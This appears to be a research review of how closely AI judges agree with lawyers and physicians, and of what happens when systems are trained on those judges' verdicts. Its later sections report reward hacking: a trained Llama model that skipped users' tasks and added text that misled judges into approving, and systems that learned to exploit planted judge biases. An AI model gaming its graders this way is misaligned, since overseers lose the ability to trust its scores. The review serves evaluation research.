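*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion after comparing an AI judge with human evaluators on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. It argues that law requires grades that are always correct, whereas AI judges are designed to be correct on average. Human graders don't meet that standard either, as the Swiss experts' differences show, so a fairer test is whether the AI judge makes more serious mistakes than a lawyer would.

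### Questions about existing contracts

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tested an AI judge on answers to questions about contracts, such as when payment is due. The judge splits each answer into separate statements, marks each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists what is missing. Its design draws on interviews with four lawyers about how they review work. One said that if a contract contains five exceptions, they check that the answer includes all five.

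The AI judge can do the same because it has the contract. With a new draft, no document contains the missing exception, so this method wouldn't find the gap in the indemnity clause unless someone supplied a list of required terms.

The team compared the AI judge's scores with lawyers' scores on two sets of answers, one private and one based on the public benchmark LegalBench.

| | Private contracts | LegalBench |
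|---|---|---|
| Same correctness score as the lawyer, after rounding | 95% | 88% |
| Correlation on correctness | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correlation on relevance, including omissions | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The 95% overstates how well the AI judge did. Enguehard and colleagues note that more than 90% of their answers are typically fully correct, so a judge that gave every answer full marks would do nearly as well. The AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the lawyers', at 0.26.

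The correlation for correctness was much higher on LegalBench, where the team had written 20 wrong or partly wrong answers by hand and added them to 150 generated ones. These planted errors may have been easier to spot than the model's own. They also increased the spread of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Two lawyers gave the same correctness score to 77% of the 150 generated answers, and to 88% when the software had split the answers into statements. They gave the same relevance score to only 53% of the whole answers and 54% of the split ones. Splitting the answers helped the lawyers agree on what was false, but not on what was irrelevant or missing.

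The researchers worked for Robin AI, a legal AI company, and Amazon Web Services. They propose using the AI judge to decide which answers lawyers can skip, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it works. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on the private contracts. They can't repeat tests on BigLaw Bench either, because it is a private benchmark from Harvey, another legal AI company. Fan and colleagues are mostly academics, though one works at Omnilex, a Swiss legal AI company.

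### Requests for legal advice

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 legal and 600 financial questions, each with 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. Their lawyers wrote the legal criteria, and an AI judge marks each one as met or not met.

To test the AI judges, the team had two experts mark GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks against the criteria. Cohen's kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The average kappa between AI judge and expert was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. These figures combine law and finance, so agreement in law alone could be higher or lower.

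Two of the three AI judges therefore applied the criteria about as consistently as the experts did. But the experts had already made much of the difficult judgment when they decided what a good answer needs. Each criterion had to contain all the information needed to check it. An equivalent criterion for the indemnity clause would be that the draft excludes claims caused by the customer's changes, and a much weaker model than the one that drafted the clause could probably check that.

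A second expert reviewed and edited the criteria, and independent experts later found 93.9% of them justified. The independent review can identify wrong criteria but not missing ones.

The way the benchmark adds up the marks could also hide a serious omission. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults, and

score = total weight of the criteria that apply to the answer / total of the positive weights

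Suppose a supplier's lawyer writes the following criteria for the indemnity clause.

| Criterion | Weight | Met by the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Covers third-party infringement claims | 10 | Yes |
| Excludes claims caused by the customer's changes | 10 | No |
| Lets the supplier conduct the defence | 7 | Yes |
| Requires prompt notice of a claim | 7 | Yes |
| Names the losses covered | 6 | Yes |

The draft scores 30 out of 40, or 0.75, even though the supplier shouldn't sign it. Akyürek and colleagues define criteria with weights of 8 or more as those an answer must meet to address the request adequately. A team that needs accept/reject verdicts should therefore reject any draft that fails any of these criteria, whatever its total score.

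### Drafting and other professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used real work products, including legal ones. Professionals in 44 occupations set tasks based on their jobs. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

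The automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. In both figures, a tie against a clear preference counts as half an agreement, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

The agreement figures pool all occupations. Even a separate figure for lawyers would rest on too few tasks to be useful, since the published set has only five per occupation and not every legal task involves drafting.

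*PLawBench* (2026) compared AI grades with human experts' grades on ten complaints and ten statements of defence, each written by a randomly selected model. Of three candidate judges, the team chose Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it agreed best with the experts on the benchmark's two other kinds of task. Another candidate agreed better on drafting, though with only 20 documents the difference could be due to chance. A team that only needs to grade drafts should choose the judge that agrees best with experts on drafts.

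*Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares an AI judge's grades of patent drafts with those of a professional patent attorney. The drafts came from a skilled human and several AI systems. On some aspects of quality, the AI judge ranked the drafts in a similar order to the attorney, but its scores were consistently higher or lower than the attorney's. On other aspects, even the rankings agreed poorly. Consistently high or low scores matter less for choosing the best of several drafts than for deciding whether one is ready to file. Because only one attorney graded the drafts, the study does not measure how closely two attorneys would have agreed.

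### Were the AI judges weaker, and what did they train on?

The four main studies from 2025 offer some evidence about weaker AI judges, but very little about synthetic training.

| Study | Was the AI judge weaker than a system it graded? | Did it train on synthetic examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Yes, weaker than GPT-5, but it had a professor's answer | No |
| Enguehard and colleagues, main AI judge | No, it was a newer version of the model that wrote the answers | No |
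| Enguehard and colleagues, smaller AI judge | Yes | In some versions, alongside human labels |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Yes, weaker than GPT-5, but it had experts' criteria | No |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Yes, weaker than Claude Opus 4.1 | Unclear |

In the Zurich study, the AI judge gave the three models it is built from scores between 40 and 57 on the exam questions, and gave GPT-5 a score of 70. Fifty answers are too few to show how well the judge grades the strongest systems.

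On OpenAI's tasks, professionals preferred o4-mini's work to a human's 29% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5. This suggests that o4-mini, which graded GPT-5's legal and financial advice, is the weaker model. The professionals rated Claude Opus 4.1 highest, but the GPT-5-based grader's agreement with them was closest to the human level on other companies' models and lower on OpenAI's own strong models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. However, Claude's lead came largely from formatting and layout, and GPT-5 was more accurate, so the result is little evidence of whether a weaker AI judge would notice a legal mistake.

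The most direct evidence comes from the smaller AI judge that Enguehard and colleagues tested, a version of Claude Haiku. On a set of answers about contracts, human reviewers marked 24 statements as incorrect and listed 857 missing points, while Haiku marked none as incorrect and listed 445 missing points. After training on human-labelled answers, Haiku listed 714 missing points but still marked no statements as incorrect.

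The team then added synthetic examples to the training data. To make them, a model deleted correct points from answers, made them incomplete, changed numbers or names, or rewrote the answer to contradict the reference. It also added sentences from its own legal knowledge. The team labelled these sentences incorrect, though some may have been true.

| Training data | Accuracy of labels | Marked incorrect | Listed as missing |
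|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.821 | 0 | 714 |
| With planted errors | 0.806 | 23 | 669 |
| With planted errors and omissions | 0.799 | 7 | 720 |
| Human reviewers | | 24 | 857 |

Haiku learned to mark statements as incorrect from examples with planted errors. It marked a similar number to the reviewers, but that doesn't show that it marked the same ones. Examples with planted omissions barely changed the number of missing points it listed, and both kinds of synthetic example slightly reduced overall accuracy. The researchers concluded that lawyers' time is better spent labelling real answers than reviewing synthetic ones.

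These examples were single answers with labelled statements, so the result may not apply to training on synthetic preference pairs. None of the four studies reports testing an AI judge trained only on such pairs. Their results support using a weaker AI judge to check a draft against a lawyer's list of required terms, but don't show that the judge would notice a missing term that isn't on the list.

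Researchers could check an AI judge's grades by having lawyers review a strong system's drafts for named clients and record every missing term before seeing the judge's verdicts. They could then calculate the judge's true negative rate with and without the lawyers' checklist.

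## Checking AI grades of clinical answers against physicians

Physicians have graded far more AI answers than mathematicians or lawyers have, so there is plenty of evidence on how well AI judges agree with physicians. But a judge can agree with them on nearly every answer and still miss the few errors that could kill a patient.

### What a clinical grader must catch

In the earlier example of a patient with chest pain, the recent long flight is a red flag, a detail that points to a dangerous cause. An answer that discusses muscle strain and heartburn may be accurate in every sentence but unsafe because it omits the possibility of a blood clot in the lung. The judge can't catch this omission by looking for a faulty line, just as it can't catch a missing exception in a contract that way.

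An unsafe dose appears in the text of an answer, but the error may be a single digit. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache, which is twice the usual maximum single dose for an adult.

An answer can also give the right diagnosis for the wrong reason. Suppose it says the patient probably has a clot because the chest hurts when pressed. Tenderness usually points to the muscles or ribs, and the real clue is the flight. A judge that checks only the diagnosis would accept the answer, but a clinician who relied on its reasoning could miss a clot in a patient whose chest isn't tender.

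Some of these errors are more harmful than others. Telling someone with a heart attack to wait could kill them, while sending someone with a tension headache to the emergency department wastes their evening.

### Weighting errors by harm

Suppose physicians find 100 wrong answers from a system and weight each one by the harm it could do. Two AI judges then grade the same answers.

| Potential harm | Weight | Wrong answers | Judge A rejects | Judge B rejects |
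|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a needless visit | 1 | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Serious but treatable | 10 | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| Life-threatening | 100 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | | | 80% | 70% |
| TNR weighted by harm | | | 36% | 87% |

Judge A has the higher TNR but accepts eight of the ten life-threatening answers. The weights are a matter of opinion, so the physicians should agree on them before they see any verdicts. The choice makes little difference to the ranking here, since judge B still leads by 80% to 58% with milder weights of 1, 3 and 10.

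Ten life-threatening answers are too few to measure either judge precisely, but a team could plant more to rule out a judge like A.

Physicians can rate the risk of harm separately from quality. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, three emergency physicians rated notes on 50 patients for completeness, readability and correctness. They also rated the risk from each kind of fault on a scale from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no identified risk). An AI judge could rate both quality and risk too, and comparing its ratings with the physicians' would show whether it recognises danger as well as error.

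### HealthBench and the test of its grader

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known set of physician-written criteria, in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations. The criteria describe content that a good answer should include or avoid. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many.

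GPT-4.1 is the judge and marks each criterion as met or not met. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and understanding the context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

To test the judge, OpenAI had physicians mark answers against the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 marks by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion. Usually two physicians marked each pair.

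OpenAI compared the judge's marks with the physicians' using macro F1. The first step is to calculate F1 separately for "met" and "not met":

F1 = 2 × cases where both gave this mark / (times the judge gave it + times the physician gave it)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer mark counts as much as the common one. The physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

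GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

For example, if a physician marks 77 of 100 cases as met and 23 as not met, a judge that agrees on 66 of the 77 and 13 of the 23 has a macro F1 of 0.71. That judge misses 10 of the 23 failures the physician found. HealthBench's judge may divide its mistakes differently, but a judge can score 0.71 and still miss many failures.

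The judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, as OpenAI claims. Pairs of physicians gave different marks about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.69.

However, the test covers only the 34 consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's summaries, and 85% of those criteria were each specific to a single conversation. A judge could be better or worse at applying these, and the test wouldn't show it.

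The physicians' marks are also less reliable as a standard in some areas than in others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 26% of cases about emergency referrals and 30% of cases about asking for missing information, compared with 19% of cases about expressing uncertainty. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so replacing a few harsh graders would change little.

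Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. A team can therefore get somewhat more consistent grades by giving physicians fuller case details, though unclear questions account for only a small part of the disagreement.

### The successors of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT. According to OpenMFM's slide review *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians reviewed every example. The new set averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the part of HealthBench that Farrow and colleagues used.

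*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, tested GPT-5.1 as a judge on 82,500 decisions about individual criteria. The judge's macro F1 was 0.779 against a group of 90 physicians, most of them residents, and 0.738 against a more senior group of 45. The gap is small and may have causes other than seniority, but a team that recruits junior doctors to save money could overestimate how well its judge agrees with specialists.

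*MedRealMM* (2026) covers Chinese online consultations that include images. GPT-5's agreement with physicians was 0.920 on faults to avoid but 0.768 on content to include, where physicians gave credit more readily. GPT-5's stricter grading of missing content may be useful in a safety check, but it would make the graded system's score too low.

### Dangerous errors that the criteria miss

All of these tests measure whether the judge applies the criteria as a physician would. Farrow and colleagues instead tested whether the criteria catch dangerous errors at all. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks, including 500 from HealthBench. Another model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. There were 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or false reassurance.

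Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. The AI judge scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's criteria.

The most common result was a tie between the original and altered answers. Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 is chance level. HealthBench reached 0.599, about what a judge would get if it favoured the original in 35% of pairs, favoured the altered answer in 15% and tied on the rest. HealthBench Professional was close to chance.

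The original answer scored higher in most HealthBench pairs for only three of the 13 error types. The criteria were among the least effective at catching wrong doses, even though the reviewers all agreed that such errors mattered. In one published example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score essentially unchanged.

Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues had better judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, regrade 2,039 HealthBench pairs. The main reason is that the errors changed facts that no criterion mentioned. A physician writing criteria can foresee that an answer might miss an emergency, but can't list every wrong number it might contain.

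Adding criteria that named the error types helped the judge catch 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors. However, it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

Checking claims against web searches caught about 78% of the errors in 380 tied pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those flags may be correct.

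### Scoring whole answers and patient summaries

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) graded whole answers with a jury of three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rated every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score was the average of the nine ratings. An answer that all three models rated 1 for accuracy but 5 for completeness and clarity would still score 3.7.

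Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers on the same scales, with at least two clinicians rating each answer. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is close to 1 when differences in scores reflect the answers and close to 0 when they reflect the graders. The jury's ICC with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury can replace clinicians, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the jury's agreement with clinicians runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury also had an easier test, because the team compared it with the average rating of several clinicians, which varies less than the individual ratings used in the other comparison. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference answer, reached an agreement of 0.44 even though it makes no medical judgement.

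The team also rescaled each grader's scores to remove differences in leniency. A jury that scored every answer a point too high would therefore do no worse, so the result is little evidence of whether its scores are right on average.

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on summaries of patients' earlier visits. Seven physicians scored the summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The judges received the original notes with each summary, so they could check each claim against its source.

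On 40 test summaries, o3-mini's median score over seven runs had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with the physicians' median. The physicians' ICC with one another, from the study that developed the scoring form, was 0.867. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, and the physicians about ten minutes. On a second set of summaries, from another hospital's records, the judge's ICC fell to 0.710.

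An AI judge can mistake tidy writing for good work. In one example, physicians gave a summary a median score of 2 out of 5 for how well it drew the patient's history together. GPT-4o gave it 5 and praised its grouping of medical themes. The reasoning model o3-mini gave it 2 because it listed separate facts without making clear to an emergency physician which problem was urgent.

### Why the agreement figures differ

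The table shows these results alongside those of *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), in which ten AI judges voted on whether a summary contained particular facts. The reference standard was the majority vote of seven physicians.

| Study | What the AI judge decides | Statistic | AI judge and physicians | Physicians and one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Whether a fact is present | Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.67 |
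| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Macro F1 | 0.71 | About 0.69 |
| Croxford and colleagues | Nine qualities of a summary | ICC | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Bedi and colleagues | Overall quality of an answer | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Graders agree more easily on narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether a summary mentions a penicillin allergy, than on broader ones, such as how complete an answer is, where two physicians can reasonably differ. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* fits this pattern. Its judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories and matched physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852).

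The statistics also use different scales. If the judge and the physician mark "met" equally often, then

kappa = 2 × macro F1 − 1

HealthBench's 0.709 would therefore correspond to a kappa of about 0.42, roughly half the kappa for checking facts. Agreement between two HealthBench physicians would correspond to a kappa of about 0.38.

*MedRealMM* uses another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which can be high even if the judge never detects a fault. Suppose a physician finds a rare fault in 4 of 100 answers, and the judge reports it in 4 others. They agree on 92 answers, so AC1 is 0.91, but kappa is −0.04 because the judge missed all four real cases. The agreement of 0.920 on faults to avoid may reflect accurate detection, but a team would need the judge's detection rate to know.

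A single figure can also hide large differences between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges helped only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends testing a judge on each criterion separately, because a judge that recognises missing facts may still be poor at recognising unsafe treatment.

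### Judges that accept their own errors

Self-preference can also affect medical judges. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether a lesion is present. Six small open-weight models answered questions from five datasets, and each later checked its own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

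This could mean that the models accept almost anything. To check, the team collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Because every answer was wrong, every acceptance was a mistake.

The analysis used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for data in which the same questions and answers appear many times. It estimates the odds that a judge accepts a wrong answer, adjusting for the judge's leniency, how convincing the writer's errors are and the question's dataset. It also adjusts for questions and answers that are unusually likely to mislead every judge or a particular one. The effect of interest is the remaining difference between the odds that a judge accepts its own errors and the odds that it accepts other models' errors.

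The table gives that effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The last column converts it to percentages for a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors.

| Judge | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Own errors accepted, if 60% of others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 78% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 83% |
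| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 89% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 93% |

All six models favoured their own errors. Medical training did not prevent this, since MedGemma, a medical model, had the highest ratio.

In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own correct answers. On average, the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but the average would be about 3 points without Gemma, which had a difference of 26 points.

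Shared blind spots probably explain part of the effect. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. Having a judge solve the problem without seeing the answer is therefore a weak safeguard when the judge is the model that made the mistake.

The correct answers came from the datasets, not from physicians who reviewed each case. The models were small and similar in size, so larger ones may behave differently.

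### Where the judge was weaker than the system

Croxford and colleagues report the clearest case of a weaker judge. Llama 3.1 8B graded summaries that included some by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and its ICC with physicians was 0.332. Training on physicians' scores raised this to 0.560, still far below o3-mini's 0.818. The ICC pools summaries by all three writers, so it doesn't show how well Llama graded GPT-4o's summaries.

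The jury in *MedHELM* also included weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B won 30% of its comparisons with other models across the medical benchmarks, while DeepSeek R1, one of the systems it graded, won 66%. But Bedi and colleagues do not report the jury's agreement with clinicians for each system. HealthBench's test also lacks this breakdown, because the data described by Borgohain and Mariathas include the answer, the criterion and the physician's mark, but not which model wrote the answer.

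In the planted-error study, GPT-4.1 was probably weaker than o3, whose answers it graded. But ties were the most common result with stronger judges too, so GPT-4.1's weakness probably wasn't the main problem there.

In a separate experiment on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with two weaker judges, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3 70B. The judges differed widely in how often they scored the correct answer higher when they used one general rubric for every question, and differed less when they used rubrics that listed the facts to check. Even with the more specific rubrics, no judge reliably detected the hardest errors, although the model that wrote those rubrics had access to the information behind the correct answers.

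## When the judge's verdicts train the system it grades

In the validation studies described so far, the evaluated system stayed the same while experts graded its answers. Training the system on the judge's verdicts pushes it towards answers the judge overrates as well as good ones, and the overrated answers may have been rare in the sample the experts graded.

### How selection concentrates the judge's mistakes

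The problem appears in best-of-N selection even without training. Suppose experts find 60 of 100 answers correct. The judge accepts all 60, rejects 35 of the 40 wrong answers and accepts the other 5. Its raw agreement with the experts is 95% and its Cohen's kappa is 0.89, which would be excellent in law or medicine.

Suppose also that the five wrongly accepted answers share a feature the judge overrates, such as a confident tone, and that the judge scores them above all the others. When the system writes N answers and the judge picks one, the chance that at least one of the N is overrated is 1 − 0.95^N, or 5% for one answer and 56% for 16.

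| Answers per question (N) | Judge accepts the chosen answer | Chosen answer is correct | Judge's TNR on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 60% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% | 7% |
| 8 | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| 16 | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 64 | 100% | 4% | 0% |

Having the judge choose among a few answers helps, because it rejects most of the wrong ones. With more answers to choose from, wrong answers that the judge overrates turn up more often, and it picks them whenever they do. The judge's true negative rate (TNR) falls from 88% to zero even though the judge hasn't changed, because the only wrong answers left are the ones it accepts.

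This is the worst case. If the judge instead gave the overrated answers the same score as correct ones, only about 8% of the accepted choices would be wrong, however large N was. A team can't tell from accept/reject verdicts which case applies, so if it plans to select answers by score or train on the scores, it should have experts grade extra answers from the highest-scoring ones.

Training on a judge's verdicts can do more damage than using them to select answers. Best-of-N can only choose from what the system already writes, whereas training makes the kinds of answer the judge overrates more common. The system may also start to write kinds of answer that weren't in the validation sample.

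### The true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models, which are judges that return only a score. Because human grades would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a system against each smaller judge and scored the results with the large model.

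The smaller judge's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's original behaviour. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors erode that gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, it would peak at d = 2, or about 150 answers per question, and return to its starting value at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets.

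Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random noise in the judge's scores can't fully explain the fall in the true score. If noise and quality were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, half of any increase in the judge's score would be real, so the true score would rise more slowly than the judge's but never fall. The fall suggests that the judge's errors become larger or more systematic as answers move away from those it was trained on.

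Larger judges and more training data led to better true scores. The size of the system mattered less. A system with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its original behaviour. Penalising the system for moving away from that behaviour had the same effect on the true score as stopping optimisation early.

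Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Once K passes about log M, further optimisation can't help and may do harm. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people. It also implies that going from 10,000 training comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 22%. The proof assumes that labels follow true quality apart from random noise. Synthetic preferences can be systematically wrong, so a judge trained on them may reach its limit sooner.

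### Training on rubrics

A developer can try to make the reward more reliable by giving the judge a rubric for each question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model wrote each rubric from a reference answer, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini use the rubrics to grade answers by Qwen2.5-7B, and trained Qwen by reinforcement learning with the grades as rewards.

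The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the same model trained on ratings GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. In a smaller experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
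| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped weak judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, a rubric raised the trained system's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, close to the 27.9% it reached with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so part of the gain may come from the system learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is more convincing because those questions have an answer key.

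Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which shares several authors with the earlier *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

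Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a new mark as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | gpt-oss-120b as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| New marks that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
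| New marks that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450 | Still rising at the end |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 39% and 65%, which are shares of new marks only, but it shows that the original error rate was a poor predictor of what the system would learn. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

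A better judge didn't fix faults in the rubrics. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained system's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without them, the panel preferred the untrained system's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

This probably happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Longer answers can collect more of these points, and little in the rubrics penalises the extra mistakes they contain. Similarly, if a team used a checklist of required terms to train a system to draft contracts, the system might include every listed term but add others that harm the client.

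No physicians or scientists graded the trained systems' answers. The panel members had matched human graders fairly well on separate tests, with a macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81, but they could share some of the training judge's mistakes.

### Why agreement on a fixed set can mislead

A judge with higher measured agreement can be worse to train on. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares small judges trained to copy the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning reached 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with that model, while a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9.

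Systems trained on the larger judge eventually got worse according to gpt-oss-120b, while those trained on the smaller one kept improving. Giving the larger judge a rubric raised its agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent the decline.

Part of the improvement came from misleading the judge. The researchers read 100 answers by one of the improving systems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it avoided the user's task and added text that misled the judge into approving. This worked on gpt-oss-120b, a far stronger model, even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which the system had never trained against. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

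A validation study also can't show when a weakness will start to matter. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. They planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, and tracked the score without the bonus separately.

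The system learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers, because training then rewarded the feature and good answers together. Exploiting the bonus could leave the system worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the system scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

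### When a strong model surpasses a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that the strong model can outperform the weaker one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with correct labels, a score of 80% recovers two thirds of the gap.

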